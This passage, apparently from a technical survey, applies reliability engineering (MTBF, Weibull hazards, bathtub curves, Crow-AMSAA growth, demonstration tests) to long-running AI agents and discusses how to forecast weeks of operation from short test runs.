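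E-Commerce Bench has much longer runs. Its harness deletes the oldest text as the context window fills, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes outside the window. Fan and colleagues count 1,495 deletions in 90 runs, about 17 per run, yet 14 of the 18 models never went bankrupt, so agents can survive repeated loss of old text. But they may learn little from a year of work under these conditions. When they bought the same item repeatedly from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices over time. The deletions may not be the cause, since Fan and colleagues did not run the year without them.

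### What developers do

In a 2026 engineering report, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which developers call context anxiety. Summarising the history did not solve this, because the same agent continued from the shortened version. The developers instead cleared the context and started a new agent with a handover file, which used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complex. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, largely lacked the behaviour, and Anthropic later called the resets "dead weight" for it. A reset schedule that suits one model may therefore be wasteful for the next. Anthropic gives no failure rates for runs with and without resets.

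Anthropic's earlier harness gave each new session a file of features marked as passing or failing their tests, a progress file, the project's version history and a start-up script (AI Engineer, 2026). Each session began by finding its working folder and reading the progress file. Garg, Huang and colleagues proposed a similar combination of checkpoints and restarts for ordinary programs in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. Checkpoints limit the work lost to a failure, and restarts make failures less likely.

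Cursor's browser project ran for a week without human intervention, with thousands of agents making about 10 million tool calls. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several measures against drift. Agents rewrote their working notes instead of adding to them, and summarised their context when it was full. Each worker handled one task, then sent the agent that had planned it a single handover with its findings and concerns. Lin reports that the error rate in the code stayed small and constant, but agents kept fixing one another's errors, so this doesn't show that each agent's hazard was constant. In another post, Cursor says its system still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". Neither post compares runs with and without these measures.

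Developers also disagree about when to summarise. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to do so at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises two common rules, which are to summarise when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals. The first leaves the agent working with outdated or wrong text for many steps, and the second can interrupt a half-finished subtask and delete information the agent still needs. Resetting between subtasks avoids the second problem.

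Some developers now also maintain the notes on a schedule. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a process that reviews past sessions and revises the notes for later sessions. Operators can approve the changes first, which lets them catch errors before they reach later sessions.

None of these reports describes an experiment that randomly assigned week-long runs to scheduled resets or uninterrupted work and compared their failure times. Such an experiment would need to give both groups the same total budget, including the tokens used for handovers, so that the reset group does not get more attempts. A third group could restart without notes but keep its files. Comparing the two reset groups would show how much the notes help, and comparing both with the uninterrupted runs would show whether a fresh context helps more than forgetting hurts.

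## MTBF, bathtub curves and reliability growth

An operator who repairs or restarts an agent after each failure ends up with a record of working periods and interruptions. Engineers usually summarise such a record with three averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. The mean time to repair is the average time from a failure until the system works again. Availability is the share of time the system works:

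availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to repair)

The four runs in the earlier example of repeated failures had six failures in 110 days, so their MTBF was 18 days. An agent with an MTBF of 30 days and two-hour repairs is available 99.7% of the time. If each failure goes unnoticed for three days before the repair, availability drops to 91%. Agents often keep working after a failure, so the time taken to notice it can reduce availability far more than the time taken to fix it.

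*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts these averages to teams of agents and tests them on 200 runs with simulated faults. It divides recovery into detecting the fault, choosing a response and carrying it out, but counts recovery time only from the moment of detection, which would leave out the three days when the fault went unnoticed. Its MTBF formula also leaves out the failure-free time at the end of each run. For the four runs, the formula gives no value for the run that never failed and an average of 8.9 days for the other three, about half the correct figure.

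### What an MTBF of 30 days means

With a constant hazard and an MTBF of 30 days, the chance that a run lasts 30 days without failing is exp(−30/30), or 37%. Half the runs fail by day 21, though people often take the MTBF to mean that a typical run lasts the full 30 days. For 95% of runs to last 30 days, the MTBF would have to be 585 days.

An MTBF also doesn't show when failures occur. The three agents in the table below all have an MTBF of 30 days but different Weibull shape parameters. We assume that each restart makes the agent as good as new, so the MTBF equals the average time a run lasts before failing.

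| Hazard during a run | Fails on the first day | Fails in the first week | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.5) | 23% | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 3% | 21% | 37% | 5% |
| Rises (k = 3) | Under 0.01% | 1% | 49% | Almost never |

For one-day jobs, the agent with the rising hazard almost never fails, while the one with the falling hazard fails nearly a quarter of the time.

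### The bathtub curve

Engineers often describe a machine's hazard as falling at first, staying level for a long time and then rising. The graph looks like a bathtub seen from the side. Defective parts cause the early failures, accidents cause the steady risk in the middle, and wear causes the late failures. No single Weibull curve has this shape, but several causes of failure together can produce it.

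Suppose 10% of an agent's runs start with a broken setup that adds a hazard of 1 per day. Every run also has a constant hazard of 0.01 per day from chance errors. A third hazard, from bad notes and clutter, grows with the cube of the run's age and reaches 0.05 per day on day 30.

| Age of run | Start | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per day | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.060 |

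The failure rate falls early on only because broken runs drop out, since no run becomes safer with age. Checking the set-up before each run would remove the early failures but not the late ones.

Each part of this curve has plausible causes in real agents. An agent may misread its instructions or start with a missing file or password. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 coding runs, and Wang and colleagues describe the failures in those runs as mostly epistemic, meaning they concerned what the agent knew or believed. Khanal and colleagues found that some runs ended before the agent completed the first subtask. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest.

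Late failures could come from a crowded context or from errors that the agent has saved and keeps using. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became erratic in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

There seem to be no published data showing all three phases in one set of agent runs. The closest example is probably the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the hazard of Llama 3.1 8B spiked early and rose again late. Across all models, craving or impulse fell from 43% of the agents' stated reasons in the first six steps to 16% in the last six, while tiredness or boredom rose to 20%.

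This is weak evidence of wear-out. The experiment lasted only 20 steps, and a model that writes about being tired may only be playing its assigned character. The agents could also see the step number, so the late rise may be a response to that number rather than to anything that built up during the run.

Khanal and colleagues report when "meltdowns" began, with a median of step 17 for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks. They don't report how many runs were still going at each step, so readers can't calculate a hazard curve from their figures.

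### Reliability growth across versions

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as its developers find and fix faults. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the 1960s that this fall often follows a power law. Larry Crow of the US Army later turned the pattern into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA after his agency. If E is the total operating time of all runs and versions so far, the expected number of failures is

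N(E) = aE^γ

and the current failure rate is its slope, aγE^(γ−1). Reliability is growing if γ is below 1. The average MTBF so far, E/N(E), is then a rising straight line on logarithmic axes.

Suppose an operator fixes each fault as it appears and records ten failures in E = 200 agent-days, at days 3, 8, 15, 27, 40, 58, 81, 110, 145 and 190 of total operation. The Laplace test checks for a trend by comparing the average failure time with what a constant failure rate would produce. At a constant rate, the n failure times would be spread evenly over the period, with an average near E/2 and a standard error of E/√(12n). Here the average is 67.7 instead of 100, and the standard error is 18.3. The average is 1.8 standard errors too early, and a constant failure rate would produce one at least this early about 4% of the time.

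The standard estimate of γ divides the number of failures by the sum of ln(E/t) over the failure times t:

γ = 10 / 16.7 = 0.60

The current failure rate is γ × 10/200, or 0.03 per agent-day, which gives an MTBF of 33 days. The plain average over the whole period is 20 days because it includes failures whose causes the operator has since fixed.

The formula for the failure rate looks like the Weibull hazard, but E is the operating time of the whole programme, not the age of one run. The table uses invented daily risks to show the difference.

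| | First day of a run | Tenth day of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8% | 2% |
| Version 2 | 4% | 1% |

The improvement from 8% to 4% is reliability growth, while the drop from 8% to 2% is a falling hazard within a run. If the operator starts many runs of version 1 together, their daily failure rate drops from 8% to 2% as they age. The Laplace test could then indicate reliability growth although nobody fixed anything. Comparing versions on runs of the same age avoids this error. METR's lengthening time horizons are growth across models and likewise don't show that any run becomes safer as it continues.

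*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the kind of record that a reliability growth analysis needs. It covers a personal-agent system that had been in continuous use since early March 2026 and had 22 published incident reports by 11 June. For 22 dated incidents over about 100 days to show a declining failure rate at the 5% level, their average date would have to fall before day 40. The test would also require data on how much work the system did each day. Because the study concerns silent failures, recent ones may still be undiscovered, which would make the failure rate appear to fall.

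### When the model changes

The power law assumes that each fix removes a fault and leaves most of the system unchanged. Replacing the agent's underlying model breaks that assumption because the model makes the agent's decisions. The new model may remove many old faults at once, add new ones, or make old workarounds harmful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that updates can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not show, and that even a small prompt edit can change an agent's behaviour.

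In the example, the fitted curve predicts 2.7 failures in the next 100 agent-days. If the operator switches models and then sees seven failures in that period, the old trend has probably ended, since the chance of seven or more under the curve is only 2% (ignoring uncertainty in the curve). The operator should start a new growth record at each change of model and keep the old failures as test cases.

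Lee suggests using repeated runs to sort failures into those that need a better model and those that need tighter control over how the agent carries out its work. An operator who cannot retrain the model can fix only the second kind between model updates.

### Demonstrating an MTBF

A demonstration test checks whether an agent meets a stated target. To show with 95% confidence that the MTBF is at least 30 days, an operator needs about 90 failure-free agent-days, because the upper bound on the failure rate after E agent-days without a failure is about 3/E. A plan that allows one or two failures takes longer but is less likely to reject an agent whose true MTBF is well above the target.

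| Failures allowed | Agent-days needed | An agent with a 60-day MTBF passes | An agent with a 120-day MTBF passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 142 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 189 | 39% | 79% |

An agent with twice the target MTBF fails the 90-day test more than three quarters of the time. The operator should set the number of allowed failures before the test starts, because anyone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 90 days without a failure from any agent. With an MTBF of 30 days, this takes about 570 days on average.

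These figures assume a constant hazard, the only case in which ninety one-day runs count as much as three 30-day runs. An agent with a rising hazard (k = 3) and an average life of ten days has a 94% chance of completing ninety one-day runs without a failure, although almost none of its runs would reach day 30. When the hazard falls over time, short runs are too strict a test. The agent with k = 0.5 in the first table has an MTBF of 30 days but is almost certain to fail at least one of ninety one-day runs.

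Testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system meets very demanding reliability targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. Aviation standards therefore also set requirements for how engineers develop and check the software.

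### Reliability frameworks for agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that classical reliability measures do not transfer directly to agents. An MTBF requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and general-purpose agents have none of these. This is a good argument against publishing one MTBF for a model, but an operator with a fixed job and a written failure rule can still calculate one for that job.

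Their own framework has twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Most models handled injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

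Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that approves the same refund in three of five runs scores 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. None of their twelve measures records when in a run a failure occurs. They list reliability over sessions of hours or days, including how to define survival, as a question for future research.

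Khanal and colleagues measured how agents' performance changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in four groups based on how long a human would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each three times per model with two harnesses. The effect of length depended heavily on the type of work. From the shortest to the longest tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A harness that let agents keep notes did not improve the long-task scores of any of the ten models.

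Some of their conclusions don't follow from these results:

- They say that success falls faster than a constant risk would predict, but their calculation treats a long task as only four times as long as a short one. With a constant hazard in human time, 76% success at five minutes would become less than 1% at two hours. The actual rate was about 52%.
- Their "variance amplification factor" compares the spread of results on long and short tasks, and they treat a high value as a sign of capability. Most of it follows from the success rates. For GLM-4.5 Air, those rates alone give 2.35, and the reported factor is 2.37. A model that passed 94% of tasks at both lengths would be better and would score about 1.
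- They estimate that splitting long tasks into short ones would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to 93%. But 93% is its chance of completing one short task. If all the parts must succeed independently, three parts give 80% and four give 74%.

In the trial run by Khanal and colleagues, censoring inflated the apparent success rates of three models by up to 15%. The models were on free accounts and used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones. The researchers replaced them in the main study.

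The Agent Delivery Engineering framework is the only one of the three designed to forecast decline in running agents. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 signals, such as repeated tool calls and failed output checks, into a "trust margin" from 0 to 100 and predicts it eight hours ahead. The main data come from 15 days of operation with six agent profiles.

The best method had an average error of 1.228 points, compared with 1.229 for assuming no change in the score. Liu also reports that 99.65% of predictions were within ten points, but a forecast of no change would have done at least as well, because the score moved by ten points or more in only two of about 13,400 checks. The method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, the same accuracy as always predicting a fall.

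Liu counts two severe declines in the 15 days. That is far too few to test the framework's hypothetical survival curves, in which agents with higher trust margins last longer. In one of the declines, several agents' scores fell at almost the same time, probably because of a shared cause, so it counts as a single event. The warning system detected all 18 scripted declines in a separate test, but Liu has not measured its false-alarm rate over months of normal operation.

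## Predicting weeks of operation from short runs

An operator who wants an agent to work for a month may have only a few days to test it. Suppose two of 20 three-day runs fail, so the estimated three-day survival is 90%. Any forecast for day 30 depends on an assumption about the hazard after day 3, which the operator has not observed.

### From three days to thirty

On a Weibull curve, ten times the duration multiplies the cumulative hazard by 10^k, so

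S(30) = S(3)^(10^k)

With two failures in 20 runs, the exact 95% interval for three-day survival, S(3), is 68% to 99%. The table gives the 30-day forecast at the estimate of S(3) and at both ends of that interval.

| Hazard during a run | Low end of interval | Estimate (90%) | High end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 22% | 66% | 95% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2% | 35% | 88% |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | Under 0.01% | 4% | 68% |

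More three-day runs would narrow the range within each row but would do little to show which row is right. The only evidence about the shape is when the failures happened within the three days. Of the runs that fail by day 3, 53% fail on the first day if k = 0.6, 35% if k = 1 and 20% if k = 1.5. With two failures, the most likely result under the falling hazard (k = 0.6) is one on the first day and one later. The chance of that result is 50% if k = 0.6, 45% if k = 1 and 32% if k = 1.5, so it does little to distinguish them. Two failures on the first day would be stronger evidence, but that result is only about twice as likely under k = 0.6 as under a constant hazard (k = 1).

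The relative error in an estimate of the Weibull shape parameter k is roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of failures. At the usual levels of significance and power, distinguishing k = 0.6 from k = 1 takes about 30 failures, or 300 three-day runs if 10% of them fail. Distinguishing k = 1.5 from k = 1 takes about 480 runs. If 300 runs gave 30 failures and an estimate of k = 1, the 95% interval for k would still be about 0.7 to 1.4, and the predicted probability of surviving 30 days would range from 8% to 61%. That range assumes that a single Weibull curve describes the whole month.

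A perfect record on short runs can also mislead. In Mittal's hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two and four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. About 15 attempts without a failure at four links are compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%. If the hazard were constant, that rate would fall to 45% at 16 links, still far above the actual 13%. Each link may be harder in a longer chain, which would help explain the drop, but an evaluator who stopped at four links would have seen no sign of it.

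### Ten times the time horizon

Forecasts for long tasks have the same problem. The three curves below agree at the 50% horizon and then separate.

| Curve | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | Task length at which success falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.1% | 3.3 times the horizon |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6% | 7.4 times the horizon |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 14% | 16 times the horizon |

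For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, ten times the horizon is 120 hours of human work. The longest tasks in version 1.1 of METR's suite take 20 to 30 hours, so results on that suite can't show which forecast is right.

These figures are about longer tasks, not longer service in a role. If a support agent has a four-hour horizon and handles 30 one-hour requests in a month, the log-logistic curve gives it a 75% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets all 30 right is about 0.02%, but a support role rarely ends with the first wrong answer. The operator needs to know two things that the horizon doesn't measure: how often a wrong answer is serious enough to count as the failure event, and whether earlier requests make later ones riskier.

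METR calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. It isn't clear, for example, whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's job with no feedback. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction to settle the question.

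The growth of horizons doesn't fill this gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that the trend compares successive generations of models and doesn't describe how reliable a single fixed model is.

### Causes that a short test misses

A forecast can fail even when the analyst has the right hazard shape for the causes of failure seen in the test. For instance, the constant hazard from the example might be right for those causes, but the full month might differ from the test in one way.

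| What the test did not include | 30-day survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| A full context adds a hazard of 0.05 per day from day 10 | 13% |
| A request that always ends the run arrives once every 60 days on average | 21% |
| A model update on day 15 doubles the hazard | 21% |
| A model update on day 15 halves the hazard | 45% |

More short runs would make the rare request more likely to appear. Twenty three-day runs total 60 days and have about a 37% chance of missing it, while 100 runs would almost certainly include it. But no number of three-day runs would reveal a problem that starts on day 10.

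Short runs can miss problems caused by the loss of old information. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a software project for months while its context was repeatedly summarized. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a subsystem in three consecutive sessions, although the subsystem already existed, unused, and the design documents were in the context each time. In a three-day test, the agent would have had little earlier work to forget and propose again.

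Some situations also take time to arise. Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the shop opened in April, about four months before the dismissal. A three-day trial would have been too short to include the 23 shifts or the dismissal. Short trials can also miss seasonal events. Test runs that all take place in one quiet week in October would not show how the agent handles Christmas orders or the end of the tax year.

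Other failures begin during the test but remain hidden until after it. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A failed backup to an external drive went unnoticed the longest. In another incident, a program captured an error message as if it were data, and the language model turned it into a false report of a crisis at the company Hugging Face. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. When the system's developers reviewed 15 incidents, they found that their audits could not have fully prevented any of them. The study includes only failures that the automated checks missed, so it doesn't show how well such checks work overall. But a three-day test that relies on them could record a run as healthy after it had failed.

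A simulated test can also miss very brief failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated smart homes with real ones. An advanced simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second, which checks of the lights' final state could not detect. Adding a second simulator did not help, because it never disagreed with the first on the cases they shared. An operator who counts brief flickers as failures can't forecast them from the simulator's record.

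The conditions in which a deployed agent runs also keep changing. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) notes that a long-lived agent depends on a changing mix of models, tools, data sources and permissions. Someone may withdraw a permission, or an employee who maintained a data source may leave. A forecast from a test under fixed conditions applies only while those conditions last.

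### What a trial period adds

A run still working on day t has a chance of S(t + s) / S(t) of lasting s more days. With 90% survival at day 3 and a constant hazard, a new run has a 35% chance of reaching day 30. The chance is 50% for a run still working on day 10 and 70% for one still working on day 20. The operator should update the forecast this way, but the chance rises only because fewer days remain.

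To see whether a trial period selects better runs, we have to compare survival over equal periods of future work. The next table shows the chance of surviving the next 30 days for a new run and for one that has just passed a ten-day trial. In the last row, four fifths of runs have a constant hazard of 0.01 per day, and the other fifth have a constant hazard of 0.16. This mixture also gives 90% survival at day 3.

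| Hazard | New run | Run that passed the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in every run (k = 0.6) | 66% | 75% |
| Constant and the same in every run | 35% | 35% |
| Rises in every run (k = 1.5) | 4% | 1% |
| Constant, but one run in five is bad | 59% | 70% |

A trial screens out bad runs only if runs differ. In the last row, it reduces the share of bad runs from 20% to 5%, although no individual run improves. In the first row, it helps because every surviving run has passed its riskiest period. The trial has no effect on later survival if all runs have the same constant hazard, and it takes up a run's safest days if the hazard rises over time.

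The benefit applies only to the run that passed the trial. If an operator tests an agent for ten days, then shuts it down and starts a new one for the real job, the first column applies to the new run. Resetting the agent after the trial can also return it to the first column, unless the run lasted because its job is easy.

The trial must also be long enough for bad runs to become apparent. Seven days would have been too short for the ReLiveGym agent that slept for three weeks. But each extra day of trial delays the decision and exposes the business to the failures that the trial is meant to find. The operator could instead treat the first weeks of real work as the trial, with close supervision and limited permissions, which may cost less.

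### Forecasts checked against longer work

No published study or deployment from 2026 appears to have used runs of a few days to forecast how many agents would last for weeks, and then checked the forecast against the actual outcome. The closest evidence compares short stages of a task with the whole task.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to make this comparison. An experimenter divides a long task into stages and starts the agent at each one with the earlier stages correctly completed. If q_i is the chance of passing stage i, the forecast for the whole task is the product of these chances:

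P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

The experimenter then runs the whole task without interruption, measures the actual success rate, P_observed, and calculates the "horizon residual", ln(P_expected / P_observed). The residual is zero if the forecast was right and positive if it was too optimistic. For example, if the agent has an 80% chance of passing each of four stages, the forecast is 41%. If it completes the whole task only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.4, and having to pass four stages in a row explains only part of the failures.

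Results that Peng and colleagues collect from two software tests suggest that forecasts from clean starting points can be far too high:

| Test | Separate stages, correct earlier work | Continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone, 98 stages in seven projects | About 80% or more | 38% for the best agent |
| ChainSWE, 304 bugs in 100 chains | 59% of bugs fixed | 37% of bugs fixed |

In ChainSWE, agents tried to fix each bug either in code where the earlier changes were correct or in code that contained their own earlier changes. Their average success rate per bug was lower when they worked from their own changes. Because this is a per-bug average, the drop is not simply the result of needing several successes in a row. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in that condition, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when the earlier code was correct. Errors left in the code probably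 explain much of the difference. An operator who tests an agent each morning on a clean copy of the company's files would miss this effect.

These results only partly test a forecast. SWE-Milestone's separate scores have not been multiplied together, and Peng and colleagues found no study that used their full procedure. The tasks are also far shorter than weeks of service. Still, the results compare the same work under two conditions, which is better evidence than comparing short tasks with unrelated long ones.

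Researchers have had more success forecasting how risk grows with the number of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to larger samples. For example, it uses 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour at query volumes orders of magnitude larger than the test, though they could be sensitive to the choice of queries.

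This forecast is for a larger number of queries, not a longer run. A million separate queries may reveal rare requests, but they don't show how an agent behaves on the thirtieth day of a run. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) extrapolates more simply, by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, and states that this assumes independent queries and fixed conditions. Applying the same method to the days of a run would assume a constant hazard.

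### A test plan

A better test would combine many short runs with a few long ones. Suppose the operator adds six 30-day runs to the 20 short ones. These would take at most 180 agent-days, the same as 60 more three-day runs. If three-day survival is 90%, the expected number of long runs that last all 30 days is 3.9 with k = 0.6, 2.1 with k = 1 and 0.2 with k = 1.5.

The operator could decide in advance to reject k = 1.5 if at least two of the six survive. That result has a 2% chance if k = 1.5, a 68% chance under a constant hazard, and a 98% chance if k = 0.6. The test can therefore reliably distinguish k = 1.5 from k = 0.6, but not from a constant hazard. The operator still needs the short runs to estimate three-day survival, which the calculation treats as known. If three-day survival were 99% instead of 90%, most runs with k = 1.5 would also last the month.

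Even a direct estimate is imprecise with only six runs. If four survive to day 30, the 95% interval for 30-day survival is 22% to 96%. But this interval requires no assumption about the shape of the hazard, and the long runs can reveal problems that start after day 3. The operator should also stagger the runs' start dates to separate the effects of age from those of calendar date.

Before the first run, the operator should write down what counts as a failure, how to measure time, and how to treat repairs and unfinished runs. Peng and colleagues also recommend fixing the tools, budget and scoring method in advance, and calculating the forecast before measuring the long runs. The scoring needs checking too, because in an audit they cite, reviewers disagreed with purpose-written tests on 1.4% of results, but with tests inherited from the original software projects on 32.4%. Scoring errors that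 frequent may explain a difference between forecast and outcome. Someone should also reread the agent's output some weeks after the test, since some failures stay hidden that long.

Running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, as Zhao proposes, separates the effect of run length from the effect of the type of work. If each length uses different tasks, the results can be confusing. In a preliminary test by Khanal and colleagues, agents earned more partial credit on long tasks than on medium ones, because the long document-processing tasks were easy for them. HORIZON, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, avoids some of this problem by comparing tasks with longer versions from the same family.

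Experimenters should publish one row of data for each run, with its task, model version, start date, length on each clock, and reason for ending. Readers can't tell whether the risk of failure changes during a run without the dates of failures. E-Commerce Bench doesn't give these dates for most of its bankruptcies.

The forecast should cover several values of the shape parameter k. For the original 20 runs, a report could give 30-day survival as 4% to 66% for k between 1.5 and 0.6, and as almost zero to 95% once it includes sampling error. The forecast should also list the conditions that must stay the same, such as the model version and the agent's permissions. If the operator publishes the forecast before the agent starts its month of work, others can check it when the month ends.
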